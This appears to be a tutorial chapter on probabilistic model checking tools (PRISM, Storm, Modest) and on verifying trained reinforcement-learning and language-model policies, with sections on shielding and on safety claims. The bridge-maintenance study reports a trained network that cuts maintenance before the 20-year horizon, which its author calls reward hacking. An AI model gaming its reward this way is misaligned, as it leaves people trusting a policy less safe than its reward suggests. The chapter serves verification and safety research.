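Each line with an arrow names an action, the states where it is available and the probabilities of the next states. The new value of s is written s'. The tool expands this text into a list of states and transitions, and returns 0.962 for the query `Pmax=? [F "delivered"]`. Larger models consist of several modules that run in parallel. Modules that share an action name take that action together.

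### How the tools differ

PRISM is the oldest of the three. Its development began in Birmingham in 1998, and its first public release was in 2001 (PRISM, 2024). It has a graphical interface with a model editor, a simulator and a graph plotter. In *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues judged PRISM the easiest to use of nine tools.

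Storm is a C++ program built for speed, with several interchangeable engines. In 2019, installing it usually meant a long build from source code with many dependencies. Installation became much easier in September 2025, when Storm's Python interface, stormpy, became installable with a single command (Storm, 2025). A newer library, Stormvogel, lets users write the model itself in Python.

The Modest Toolset covers the widest range of models. Its language, Modest, can describe random delays with any distribution and quantities that change continuously, such as a temperature. The toolset contains a simulator, modes, and a model checker, mcsta, which can keep very large models on disk. According to the 2019 comparison, both run on all major operating systems, but only from the command line, and they have less documentation than PRISM.

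All three are under active development. PRISM 4.11, the current version, dates from 9 October 2026 and adds discounted rewards and a linear-programming method for MDPs. Storm (2026) reached version 1.14 in August, with support for the HiGHS solver.

### Moving models between tools

JANI is a common format for model descriptions, based on JSON. Like the PRISM language, it describes a model through variables and rules. It is readable but tedious to write by hand, so tools usually generate it from other languages.

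Such descriptions don't suit a model that another program has produced state by state. In *UMB*, Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) wrote out a random model state by state in the PRISM language. PRISM read 10,000 states within seconds but could not read 100,000 within an hour, although it takes only seconds to read compact descriptions of models with tens of millions of states.

Their alternative, the unified Markov binary format (UMB), stores the states and transitions directly as lists of numbers. For the delivery robot the main lists are:

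| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Where each state's actions begin | 0, 2, 3, 4 |
| Where each action's outcomes begin | 0, 3, 6, 7, 8 |
| Next state for each outcome | 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 |
| Probability of each outcome | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.48, 0.02, 1, 1 |

Numbering starts at 0. The start state has the actions from 0 up to but not including 2, which are action 0, "short", and action 1, "long". Action 1 has outcomes 3, 4 and 5, which lead to state 1 with probability 0.5, state 0 with probability 0.48 and state 2 with probability 0.02. Model checkers hold models in memory in much the same form, so mcsta can use a UMB file without converting it.

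On 36 benchmark models, all three tools loaded UMB files much faster than they built the same models from PRISM or JANI descriptions. Complete runs, including model checking, were also consistently faster, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. But a tool must first build the model to create the UMB file, so the format saves time when several tools or queries use the same model. The files were about as large as those in Storm's older text format.

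UMB also lets users combine the strengths of different tools. For a model of an attack on Bitcoin, Storm built 11,475 states, merged them into 7,551 by bisimulation and wrote the UMB file in under three seconds. mcsta then used an algorithm that Storm lacks to compute a time-bounded probability in 13 seconds, whereas Storm alone had no result after two minutes.

PRISM added support for the UMB format in January 2026, and Storm (2026) added it in May. A shared test suite checks whether a model stays the same when one tool writes it and another reads it, and these tests have revealed many subtle differences between the tools. UMB cannot yet store parametric probabilities or policies.

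### A session with Storm

The Orchard model from earlier sections comes from the tutorial by Volk and colleagues and follows the rules of First Orchard, a version of the game. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, and a raven starts five steps away. In each round the players throw a die. Four faces each show a kind of fruit, and the players pick one piece of that kind if any is left. The other two faces show a basket, which lets the players pick any piece, and a raven, which means the raven moves one step closer. The players win together if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives.

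Each state of the model records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's distance and the latest throw. It leaves out the number of players, because they cooperate, and the contents of the basket, because these follow from the fruit missing from the trees. The user writes Python functions that return the available actions and the possible next states, and Stormvogel explores every state reachable from the initial one.

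The result has 22,469 states, which matches a count from the rules. During play, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible combinations of fruit and five possible raven distances, which gives 3,120 positions. Each position needs one state before the throw and six after it, for a total of 21,840 states. The remaining 629 states are finished games.

The same kind of count reveals an error in the tutorial's PRISM version of the model. One module has an action called `nochoice`, and another has one called `noChoice`. They were presumably meant to be the same action, but the difference in capitalization makes them separate. Storm therefore reports 29,354 available actions over all states, five more than the rules give. The extra actions occur in the five states where the players have already won and do nothing there, so no answer changes. A similar typing error elsewhere in a model could change the answer,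 and the model checker would give no warning.

**Trying a small version.** Volk and colleagues first build a game with two apples, two cherries, a raven two steps away and a four-sided die. It has only 90 states, few enough to inspect on screen. Suppose two apples and one cherry are left, the raven is still two steps away, and the die shows the basket. Taking an apple leaves one piece of each kind. Three of the four faces then pick a piece, and the fourth moves the raven, so the probability of winning is

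3/4 × 8/9 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 19/24 ≈ 0.792.

Here 8/9 is the probability of winning with one piece left and the raven two steps away, and 1/2 is the probability with one piece of each kind and the raven one step away. Taking the cherry instead gives a lower probability, 20/27 ≈ 0.741, because it leaves two apples and any later throw of "cherry" is wasted. Storm computes the same two values and selects the apple.

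**Asking questions.** For the full game, Storm gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Highest probability of winning | 0.631 |
| Highest probability of winning, given that the raven gets within one step | 0.320 |
| Shortest average game under any policy | 20.88 rounds |
| Longest average game under any policy | 22.34 rounds |

A multi-objective query shows that the longest games come from poor play. If the policy must win with probability at least 0.6, the maximum average game length is below 22.34 rounds.

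The tutorial then replaces each face's probability of 1/6 with the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The best policy now wins with probability 0.432 if the die is as unfavourable as possible and 0.796 if it is as favourable as possible. Volk and colleagues conclude that this small change to the die matters much more than how the players choose. As in the earlier lift-door example, the interval model lets the bias change during a run, so a die with a fixed bias may not reach these extremes.

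**Changing the settings.** Value iteration took 0.015 seconds, optimistic value iteration 0.018 and policy iteration 0.24, and their results agree to six decimal places. The error guarantee of optimistic value iteration therefore adds only 0.003 seconds on this model. Loosening the precision setting from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 lowers the reported probability to 0.582. The session can also use decision diagrams or bisimulation, which shrink this model as described earlier. This game is small enough not to need them, but the same commands work on models where memory is limited.

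### Benchmarks and competitions

Many developers test whether a new algorithm is faster on the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models started alongside the first tool competition, QComp 2019. The models include network protocols, fault trees, queueing systems and planning problems, originally written in half a dozen languages. Each comes with a JANI translation, so developers can try any tool that reads JANI on all of them.

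QComp 2019 compared nine tools on 100 instances, each consisting of a model with fixed sizes and one query. Of these, 36 were MDPs, 18 were discrete-time Markov chains, and the rest were continuous-time models. Each tool had 30 minutes per instance on an ordinary desktop computer, and its answer had to be within 0.1% of a reference value. The organisers computed the reference values with the most trustworthy method available for each model and invited participants to refute them. One reference value turned out to be wrong because of an error in translating the model.

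The ranking depended on the settings. Four model checkers supported the same 43 instances:

| Tool | Solved with default settings | Solved with settings chosen for each instance |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 39 | 41 |
| Storm | 37 | 43 |
| mcsta | 31 | 31 |
| ePMC | 28 | 28 |

Hahn and colleagues note that the PRISM and Storm teams found their best settings by trying every engine beforehand, which ordinary users can't be expected to do. The middle column is the better guide for those users.

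The choice of instances also affected the results. Every team submitted a wish list, and the organisers favoured models that several teams had asked for. This gave each tool some instances that suited it and some that suited its rivals, but the mix reflects what tool developers find interesting, which may differ from what engineers need. The 43 shared instances were all in the PRISM language, because PRISM could not take part in the others. Specialised tools look weak in any overall count but can still be the right choice. The planner Probabilistic Fast Downward handled only nine of the 100 instances but was the fastest tool on six of those.

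Even a large, varied benchmark set can miss a whole class of problems, such as the runtime-monitoring models on which Hartmanns and colleagues saw value iteration fail.

The 2020 competition reused the 100 instances and compared tools by the kind of correctness guarantee they offer. The 2023 edition moved to harder problems, such as partial observability and uncertain probabilities. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* describes 19 tools in ten categories, only six of which include experiments. The category for partially observable MDPs uses three instances, too few to say which tool is best. It also notes that most papers on such problems test a prototype that nobody develops further.

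### What people have used it for

The 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorts about 400 application papers from PRISM's online bibliography by subject and year. The early papers are mostly about randomised distributed algorithms and communication protocols. Papers on biology, security and safety-critical systems followed. In recent years, robotics papers have become more common, and the focus has shifted from checking finished designs to synthesising policies.

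**Herman's protocol** is one of the early case studies. It restores a ring of N processes, with N odd, to a single token when the ring holds several. At each step, every process with a token keeps it or passes it to the next process, with probability 1/2 each, and two tokens that meet cancel out. The model is a Markov chain, and the aim is to find the starting position that takes longest on average to reach a single token.

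With three tokens at distances a, b and c around a ring of N processes, the expected time is 4abc/N, because each step lowers abc by N/4 on average until two tokens meet and the product becomes 0. The expected time is longest when the distances are equal, at 4N²/27, or 12 steps for nine processes. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured that no other starting configuration has a longer expected time, including those with more than three tokens. They supported the conjecture by model checking, but each check covers only one ring size. Other researchers proved it for all sizes more than ten years later.

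A 2006 study of **Bluetooth device discovery** used decision diagrams to store large, regular models compactly. Two devices that have not yet met hop between radio frequencies and can find each other only when both use the same one. Researchers built several Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states to compare versions of the protocol specification. An array with one number per state would not have fitted into an ordinary computer's memory at the time. The analysis showed how much the results depended on the protocol version and the modelling assumptions.

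**NAND multiplexing** builds reliable circuits from unreliable gates by replacing each wire with a bundle of copies and each gate with a row of gates, so that a few faults don't change the majority. If a fraction x of the wires in each input bundle carries a 1 and each gate errs with probability ε, then on average a fraction 1 − ε − (1 − 2ε)x² carries a 1 after the next row. In very large bundles, the signal survives any number of rows if ε is below about 0.089 and fades if it is above. In small bundles, random variation also matters, and a Markov chain can model it. Researchers used model checking on such chains to measure the effect of slight changes in gate reliability, and found a flaw in an earlier analysis of the design.

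**PIN-block attacks** can be modelled as an MDP in which the attacker chooses the actions. Banks check PINs with special hardware, and an attacker who can send it unexpected sequences of requests may learn something from each reply. Guessing a four-digit PIN takes about 5,000 attempts on average, but 14 yes-or-no replies would be enough if each one halved the number of candidates. The optimal policy is the attack that finds the PIN most efficiently, and designers can use it to see which requests reveal too much.

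One planning system uses probabilistic model checking to compute policies for underwater vehicles that collect data from submerged sensors. In a real-world trial, one of the few in this field, these policies did better than the existing hand-designed ones. Another project ran multi-objective model checking inside the control software of mobile robots in offices and care homes, and repeated it as the robots' maps changed.

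Researchers at the engineering company ABB used Markov chains to study an industrial control system with more than 100 components. They worked out how failures of individual components affect the reliability of the whole system, which helps engineers decide where a more reliable component is worth its price.

These examples show that the method is useful in many fields, but not how often it succeeds. PRISM's creators wrote the survey and chose examples that illustrate the tool's benefits, and researchers seldom publish an attempt that failed because the model was too large or the data too poor. Outside confirmation is also uncommon. One exception is a study of a signalling pathway in cells, whose predictions later agreed with laboratory experiments.

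Industrial use is harder still to judge, because Kwiatkowska and colleagues do not count it. ABB is the only company whose researchers they mention by name. PRISM's news page lists a prize-winning paper on cloud computing by two researchers at Fujitsu. Hensel, Junges and colleagues refer to "a set of industrial case studies" in *Riding the Storm in a Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape*. The published evidence comes mainly from universities, often with the tools' developers among the authors, though companies may use the tools without publishing.

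## Checking trained reinforcement-learning policies

A policy can come from reinforcement learning instead of a model checker. An agent tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a training algorithm changes its policy to raise the average total reward. The policy is typically a neural network, a function that turns a description of the state into an action and contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

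A high reward does not guarantee that such a policy is safe. Suppose the delivery robot's trainers give it a reward of −1 for each attempt until it delivers or crashes, so that it learns to finish quickly. Perfect training then produces "always short", which delivers with probability 0.889, although 0.962 was possible. More training would not help, and a penalty for crashing would change the best policy only if it were larger than the total penalty for 11.18 attempts, the break-even point calculated earlier.

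Training can also fail to find the policy that maximizes its reward, and rare failures hardly affect the average reward. But a trained network is a policy, so combining it with a model of its environment gives a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the probabilities of events in that chain.

### Building the chain from the network's answers

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool of that name, which connects trained networks to Storm. The user supplies the environment as an MDP in the PRISM language, and the tool builds the induced chain as it explores:

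1. Start from the initial state of the MDP.
2. Give the network the state and read off the action it selects.
3. Add the possible next states of that action, with their probabilities from the MDP. Ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state, except where the query is already decided, for example after a crash.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm.

For the robot trained to finish quickly, the tool needs to query the network only in the start state. The network outputs "short", so the chain has three states and Storm returns 0.889.

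The tool uses only the network's outputs, so a small network, a huge one and a handwritten list of rules produce the same chain if their outputs match. The result is exact for the given model, apart from numerical errors in the model checker. However, the tool has to run the network once for every reachable state, and building the chain usually takes far longer than checking it. For a model of an Atari game, building took 1,997 seconds and checking took 0.28 seconds.

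Many training algorithms produce networks that output a probability for each action. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the chain moves from s to t with probability

Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, t).

Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applies this formula to policies that run on quantum circuits, where measurement makes the choice of action random. The resulting chain is exact if the assumed hardware noise is correct and an idealised approximation otherwise.

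Using only the most likely action would give the wrong answer. If the robot's network picks the short route with probability 0.6 and the long one with 0.4, the true delivery probability is 0.68/0.748 ≈ 0.909, but a chain built from the likelier action gives 0.889. Checking the whole MDP gives only a range, from 0.889 to 0.962. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) makes the same comparison on benchmark tasks and notes that checking the whole MDP also runs out of memory sooner.

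How much smaller the chain is depends on the task. Gross and colleagues tested the tool on games and small planning problems. Two studies from March 2026 apply it to maintenance and supply problems. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network to maintain three bridges. The other study, *COOL-MC* (2026), examines a network that orders platelets for a blood bank.

| Query | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Result | Time |
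|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 0 | 5 s |
| A bridge fails within 20 years | 156,579 | 27,856 | 0.0355 | 51 s |
| Steps until a collision, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 471 on average | 56 min |
| Platelets run out within 200 steps | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 0.029 | not given |

On the collision grid, the policy still reaches 93% of the states, but the number of transitions falls from 119 million in the MDP to 29 million in the induced Markov chain. This reduction let Storm check the chain on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, where it had failed on the MDP. On a 12 × 12 grid, it failed on the chain as well.

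### What the reward conceals

In the bridge study, the network chooses each year how much maintenance each bridge gets, from a budget that refills every four years. Its reward for each year without a failure is higher if it spends less. Under the trained network, a bridge fails with probability 0.0355, although another policy could achieve 0. A lack of money does not explain the difference, because the network almost never exhausts its budget (probability about 10⁻⁶), and unspent money expires at the next refill. Most of the deterioration rates are invented, so 0.0355 does not estimate the risk for real bridges, but the trained policy still does worse than is possible within the model.

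Gross then fed the network a false date, so that its input always showed one of the last four years. The failure probability rose to 0.075. The network has evidently learned to save on maintenance near the end, because it is not penalized if the bridge fails after year 20. Gross calls this reward hacking. The reward itself may also be at fault, because even a perfectly trained network would have the same incentive. A graph of average reward during training would not reveal this behavior.

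Queries can also show how a failure happens. In the platelet model, the probability of running out within 200 steps is 0.029, and the probability of running out without first dropping below five units is 0.015. So about half of the shortages occur without a period of low stock in which staff could step in.

### Language models as policies

The procedure needs only an action from the policy for each state it queries, so the policy can also be a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turn each state into a text prompt and translate the reply into an action. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. If the model later runs with a different seed, the verification result no longer applies, because the model may choose different actions.

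They tested five small open language models on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with holes, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. In the taxi task, three of the five ran out of fuel with probability 1, while the trained network never did. The five models were small enough to fit on one ordinary computer in 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

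The fifth model, Mistral, never falls into the water, but it also never reaches the goal, because its chain has only four states and any route to the goal passes through at least seven. A safety query needs to be paired with a query about success, since a policy can pass the safety query without ever reaching the goal.

Running the language models took most of the time. The slowest case that finished, DeepSeek-R1 on Frozen Lake, took 15,276 seconds (over four hours) for 17 states. On a stock-trading task, the same model had produced no result after five hours, while Llama 3.2 took 678 seconds for 691 states, and its policy had a 0.15 probability of bankruptcy.

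A language model can instead write the policy once. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the weights of small neural networks as plain numbers. The prompt contains the PRISM model, the property and the shape of the network. This is feasible because the neurons in these networks compute max(0, z) for a weighted sum z, and two of them can test a threshold exactly. For a whole number f,

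max(0, f − 3) − max(0, f − 4)

is 1 if f is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Further neurons can combine such tests into rules like "if there is a passenger and fuel is at least 4, drive on".

In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first complete network achieved the optimal probability. The tasks were Frozen Lake (17 states, optimum 0.822), a taxi with two jobs (8,560 states, optimum 1) and stock trading (14,551 states, optimum 1). The task models are public, so the language models may have seen them in training.

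The experiments also show why the final check is necessary. One requirement was that the taxi complete two jobs and never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then revised the weights using a list of the remaining mistakes, which raised this share to 98.4% but lowered the probability to 0. The share counts all states equally, whereas the probability depends on the states the taxi actually visits, and a wrong action in one of those can make every run fail. After Storm detected this failure, the language model repaired the network in one round.

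A policy can also give the correct probability for one query and still fail in states that the query doesn't cover. Gross checked the six networks written for two taxi jobs on a third job. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The first query ended after the second job, so it didn't cover the states where those two networks fail.

### Continuous states

COOL-MC can't list the states of a robot whose position or speed is a real number. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise methods, which examine a single decision, from multi-step methods, which follow the policy through whole runs. The most mature tools for continuous inputs are step-wise. They can prove, for instance, that a network never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, for any sensor noise within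 given limits.

These tools take a range of inputs to the network and compute bounds on its output. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, x) and the output is their difference. For x between 0 and 1, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Splitting the input range in half narrows the bounds to −0.5 and 0.5. Better bounding methods track how the neurons depend on each other, but computing the exact output range is NP-hard, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

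Step-wise methods need no model of the environment, so they can't give the probability that a run ends badly. Combining bounds on the network's output with a model makes it possible to compute that probability. The program divides the continuous states into cells, bounds the network's output on each cell, and uses these bounds to build an interval MDP that covers every state in each cell.

Suppose the delivery robot's network also reads the corridor's brightness, which doesn't affect the trip but changes the network's choice of route. For every brightness, a bounding tool puts the probability of taking the short route between 0.2 and 0.5. Each attempt then has a probability of 0.56 to 0.65 of delivering, 0.29 to 0.404 of turning back and 0.036 to 0.06 of crashing. The interval methods described earlier give an overall delivery probability between 0.903 and 0.948, while the true range is 0.915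 to 0.940. The interval range is wider because the model lets the three probabilities vary separately, although the probability of taking the short route determines all of them. If the brightness range is split into two cells, with short-route probabilities of 0.2 to 0.35 and 0.35 to 0.5, the result narrows to 0.910 to 0.944.

The method guarantees a bound that is valid for every continuous state, but the bound may be too loose to settle the question, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Unlike COOL-MC, the method also needs access to the network's internals. Gross and colleagues mention an abstraction method by Bacci and Parker for randomised policies that relies on mixed-integer programs, which restricts the kinds of network it can handle.

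Giving up certainty makes checking much faster, at least for single decisions. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. For multi-step methods, the survey found no standard benchmarks.

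### Environments without a model

If no model of the environment is available, a program can learn one alongside the policy. A second network, the encoder, maps each observation to one of finitely many latent states, and the program learns the transition probabilities between those states. The policy also chooses its actions based on the latent state, so a model checker can analyse the chain it induces. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) points to recent work that learns such models with a measurable error and requires only that the environment can be simulated.

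Suppose that in every state, turning the learned distribution over next states into the true one means moving at most ε of the probability. Then the probability of any event within k steps differs between the learned and true chains by at most kε. This is because we can run the two chains together from the same starting state so that, while they are in the same state, they move to different states with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that they differ at any point within k steps is therefore at most kε. With ε = 0.001, if the learned probability of a crash within 20 steps is 0.03, the true probability is at most 0.05. Over 1,000 steps, kε reaches 1, so the bound no longer limits the true probability.

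The guarantee is statistical because ε is estimated from samples. The argument also holds only if ε is valid in every state the policy can reach, and data from typical runs may not cover them all. Delgrange describes current error estimates as conservative and notes that they often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because no forklift passed while the robot was collecting data. If the policy starts using the shortcut, it leaves the region where the error estimate was valid.

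Delgrange therefore objects to training first and verifying afterwards, and proposes that agents update the model, its error estimate and the verification together as they learn. This proposal is a research agenda without experiments. The bridge network took only 51 seconds, so repeating the check after each change to the policy already seems practical when a model is available and small.

### Policies with memory

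COOL-MC assumes that the network's output depends only on the current state. A recurrent network violates this assumption because its output also depends on a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises past observations. The chain would have to include the hidden state, which can be different for each history. With four possible observations per step, there are about 10¹² histories after 20 steps. Earlier work replaced the recurrent network with a finite automaton, which can be combined with the MDP in an ordinary product, but the size of the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the hidden state.

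Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask a more modest question. Given that the agent is in a certain state, for what share of the hidden states that it could have there does it choose a bad action? Their method, RNN-ProVe, works as follows:

1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which states of the environment.
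2. Train a classifier on these records to recognise feasible hidden states.
3. Draw hidden states at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Count how often the policy chooses a bad action from them.

The error margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate and two sampling errors, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, about 10,400 samples for the classifier and another 10,400 for the policy are enough for a 5% margin with 99.9% confidence.

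On a 4 × 4 navigation grid, an exact calculation took 223 seconds and found that 1.44% of the feasible hidden states produce actions that lead to collisions. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42% in 0.03 seconds, with a margin of one percentage point. Without the classifier, sampling gave 23.87%, because most random hidden states never occur in practice. On a 16 × 16 grid, the comparison method did not finish within 45 minutes, and RNN-ProVe reported 0.79% with a margin of 2.61 points, which is compatible with any rate from zero to 3.4%.

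This guarantee is statistical and concerns feasible hidden states rather than runs. Each state counts equally, however often it arises, so a share of 1% could correspond to a collision in most runs or in hardly any. The guarantee also depends on how well the training data cover the feasible histories, as Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge. A designer who needs the probability of a collision per run can simulate complete runs of the recurrent policy and apply the sample bounds from the section on learning from data.

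### Shielding

A shield blocks unsafe actions instead of measuring how often they cause harm. Before training, a model checker computes, for each action in each state, the lowest crash probability still achievable after taking that action. The shield allows only actions for which this probability is below a set limit, and it replaces any other action the network picks with an allowed one.

For the delivery robot, the lowest achievable crash probability is 0.038 after a long attempt and 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.038 ≈ 0.104 after a short one. A shield with a limit of 0.05 therefore blocks the short route. With the shield, the robot trained to finish quickly delivers with probability 0.962 instead of 0.889, but its average number of attempts rises by 73%, from 1.111 to 1.923. The limit needs to be chosen more carefully in longer tasks, because small risks accumulate. A shield that accepts a risk of 0.01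 at every step allows a total risk of 0.63 over 100 steps.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, used a shield to train a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The model has 717 states and is based on about 17,000 patient records. Storm first computed that the probability of survival is between 0.633 and 0.8751 under any policy. The policy network learned to copy an optimal policy, then continued with reinforcement learning while the shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The trained network reached the maximum survival probability of 0.8751.

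This shield already contained the complete solution, and the network had started from an optimal policy, so the experiment can't show how much a shield helps when only the dangers are known. In 93.4% of the states, the input that mattered most to the network was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. This suggests that the network largely continues earlier doses instead of responding to the patient, a weakness that its survival probability does not show. Gross warns that such a rule could fail on patients outside the model.

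A shield's guarantees depend on the accuracy of its model. Delgrange notes that current methods for building safety into training either need an accurate model of whatever affects safety, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. According to Marzari and colleagues, run-time shielding has so far worked mainly in small, discrete tasks. A shield used only during training provides no guarantees once it is switched off, so the trained network must then be checked separately.

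### Why not compute the best policy directly?

Checking a trained policy requires an MDP of its environment, and a model checker can compute an optimal policy from that same MDP. In the platelet study, *COOL-MC*, Storm solved the full MDP, which has 1.7 million states. The lowest possible probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The trained network's probability is 0.029, roughly 90 million times higher.

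The comparison is somewhat unfair because the network was trained to balance shortages against expired platelets, whereas a policy that only avoids shortages is not penalised for over-ordering. A fair comparison would use a policy that minimises the same combined objective, which a model checker could also have computed.

Training can scale further than analysing the full MDP, because a single policy's chain can fit into memory when the MDP does not, as on the 10 × 10 collision grid. But on that grid the advantage lasted for at most two more sizes, and partial exploration, which builds only the likely part of an MDP, can also find near-optimal policies for some models that are too large to store.

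Gross adds that an optimal policy from Storm is a table that lists an action for each state number, so it has no entry for a patient who matches none of the 717 states. A network takes 47 measurements as input and can output an action for any values. Its actions for patients outside the 717 states may well be sensible, but the verified probability doesn't cover them.

The better reason to check a network is that it often exists already, trained in a detailed simulator that no model checker could handle, and someone has to decide whether to trust it. For this situation, Gross suggests in the bridge study that a small hand-built MDP can be used to debug the policy. The probabilities apply only to the small model, but the policy's behavior, such as skipping maintenance before a deadline, may well show up elsewhere.

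If the full MDP can be solved, it makes sense to do that first, because the optimum shows how much less safe the network's policy is than the best possible one. If the gap is as large as it was in the platelet case, the computed policy is the better one to use or copy.

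## From a verified probability to a safety claim

Suppose the designers improve the delivery robot until a model checker returns a crash probability of 0.000001 per mission. To conclude that the robot is acceptably safe, they need six further premises:

1. The model's states and transitions cover what can happen.
2. Its probabilities are right and stay right.
3. The formula captures the harm.
4. The computation is correct.
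5. The robot runs the policy that they checked.
6. The threshold suits the number of missions.

A small doubt about these premises can matter more than the computed number. If there is a 1% chance that one of them is badly wrong, and the crash probability would then be 0.001, the overall probability is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

which is eleven times the computed value. Reducing the computed value to 10⁻⁹ would still leave about 10⁻⁵.

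### Whether the model fits the world

A model checker treats any event without a transition as impossible. If the model omits wet floors, the computed probability of failure excludes the robot slipping on one. Dickson (2024) gives a larger example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that internal bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

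Hazard analyses and incident records can support the claim that a model is complete, and any logged run that the model cannot reproduce refutes it. Logs alone are not enough, since ruling out an unmodelled event with a probability above one in a million takes about three million missions. Critics can always object that something is missing, and the best reply is that the model doesn't have to be accurate as long as it allows too much behaviour rather than too little. If the designers don't know how people in the corridor behave, they can leave people's movements nondeterministic and compute the maximum crash probability. They can also change the environment to fit the model, for instance by locking the corridor while the robot uses it.

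A model's transition probabilities can become inaccurate after the model has been checked. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has completed a million test miles safely. That record may not predict future safety if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Recent data can support the probabilities, and an interval MDP can express the remaining uncertainty as ranges of probabilities, so that the check gives bounds on the result.

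Dalrymple and colleagues also use a bound, much like the one for learned models in the previous section, to answer the objection that every model contains errors. If a policy is certain to meet its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the policy meets the specification over n real steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 0.999, so model error alone could cause failures with probability 0.001, a thousand times the computed 10⁻⁶. Claiming a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ would require an ε of about 10⁻⁹, and showing that from data would take about three billion steps without a discrepancy.

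Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, notes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a model's safety. One reason is that a policy shapes the states it encounters, as Marzari and colleagues stress, so even when the model's average error is low, the policy may spend much of its time in states where the model is least accurate.

### The formula, the computation and the policy

If "crashed" labels the runs in which the robot's bumper sensor triggers, a run in which someone falls while jumping out of the way counts as a success. Synthesis can make this worse, because the policy with the least bumper contact may drive fast and avoid hitting people only because they jump. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

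Designers can test the formula by writing past accidents as runs and checking that each counts as a failure. No formula will capture harm completely, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. Outsiders can also inspect and challenge a written formula. It often helps to define harm for the whole system, because a collision is fairly easy to define even if nobody can define what it means for a car's camera software to recognise every object correctly.

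The easiest premise to support is that the computation is correct. Tools sometimes return wrong answers, but sound algorithms and certificates address this. The precision setting also matters for rare events. With an absolute error of up to 10⁻⁶, a result of 10⁻⁶ only shows that the true value lies between 0 and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The deployed policy can differ from the checked one in ways that are easy to overlook. When Gross and colleagues verified language models, each policy consisted of a prompt template, a language model and a parser that turned the reply into an action. Rewording the prompt therefore creates a new policy, even if the language model stays the same. Designers can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, code and settings, and check that it still matches each time the system starts. Regulators and customers need such evidence too. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026),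 notes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it applies to the system in front of them.

One objection is that useful systems keep changing. They can still change between releases if the designers repeat the check each time.

### One in a million, a million times

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each complete ten missions a day reaches a million missions in 100 days. If the missions are independent, the probability of at least one crash is

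1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

Keeping this below 1% requires a crash probability of about 10⁻⁸ per mission. Any constant positive probability leads to an accident given enough missions, so a requirement of no accidents would also rule out human porters. A better requirement limits how often accidents of each severity may happen per year. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a societal risk curve. We can then check the assumed number of missions against fleet records.

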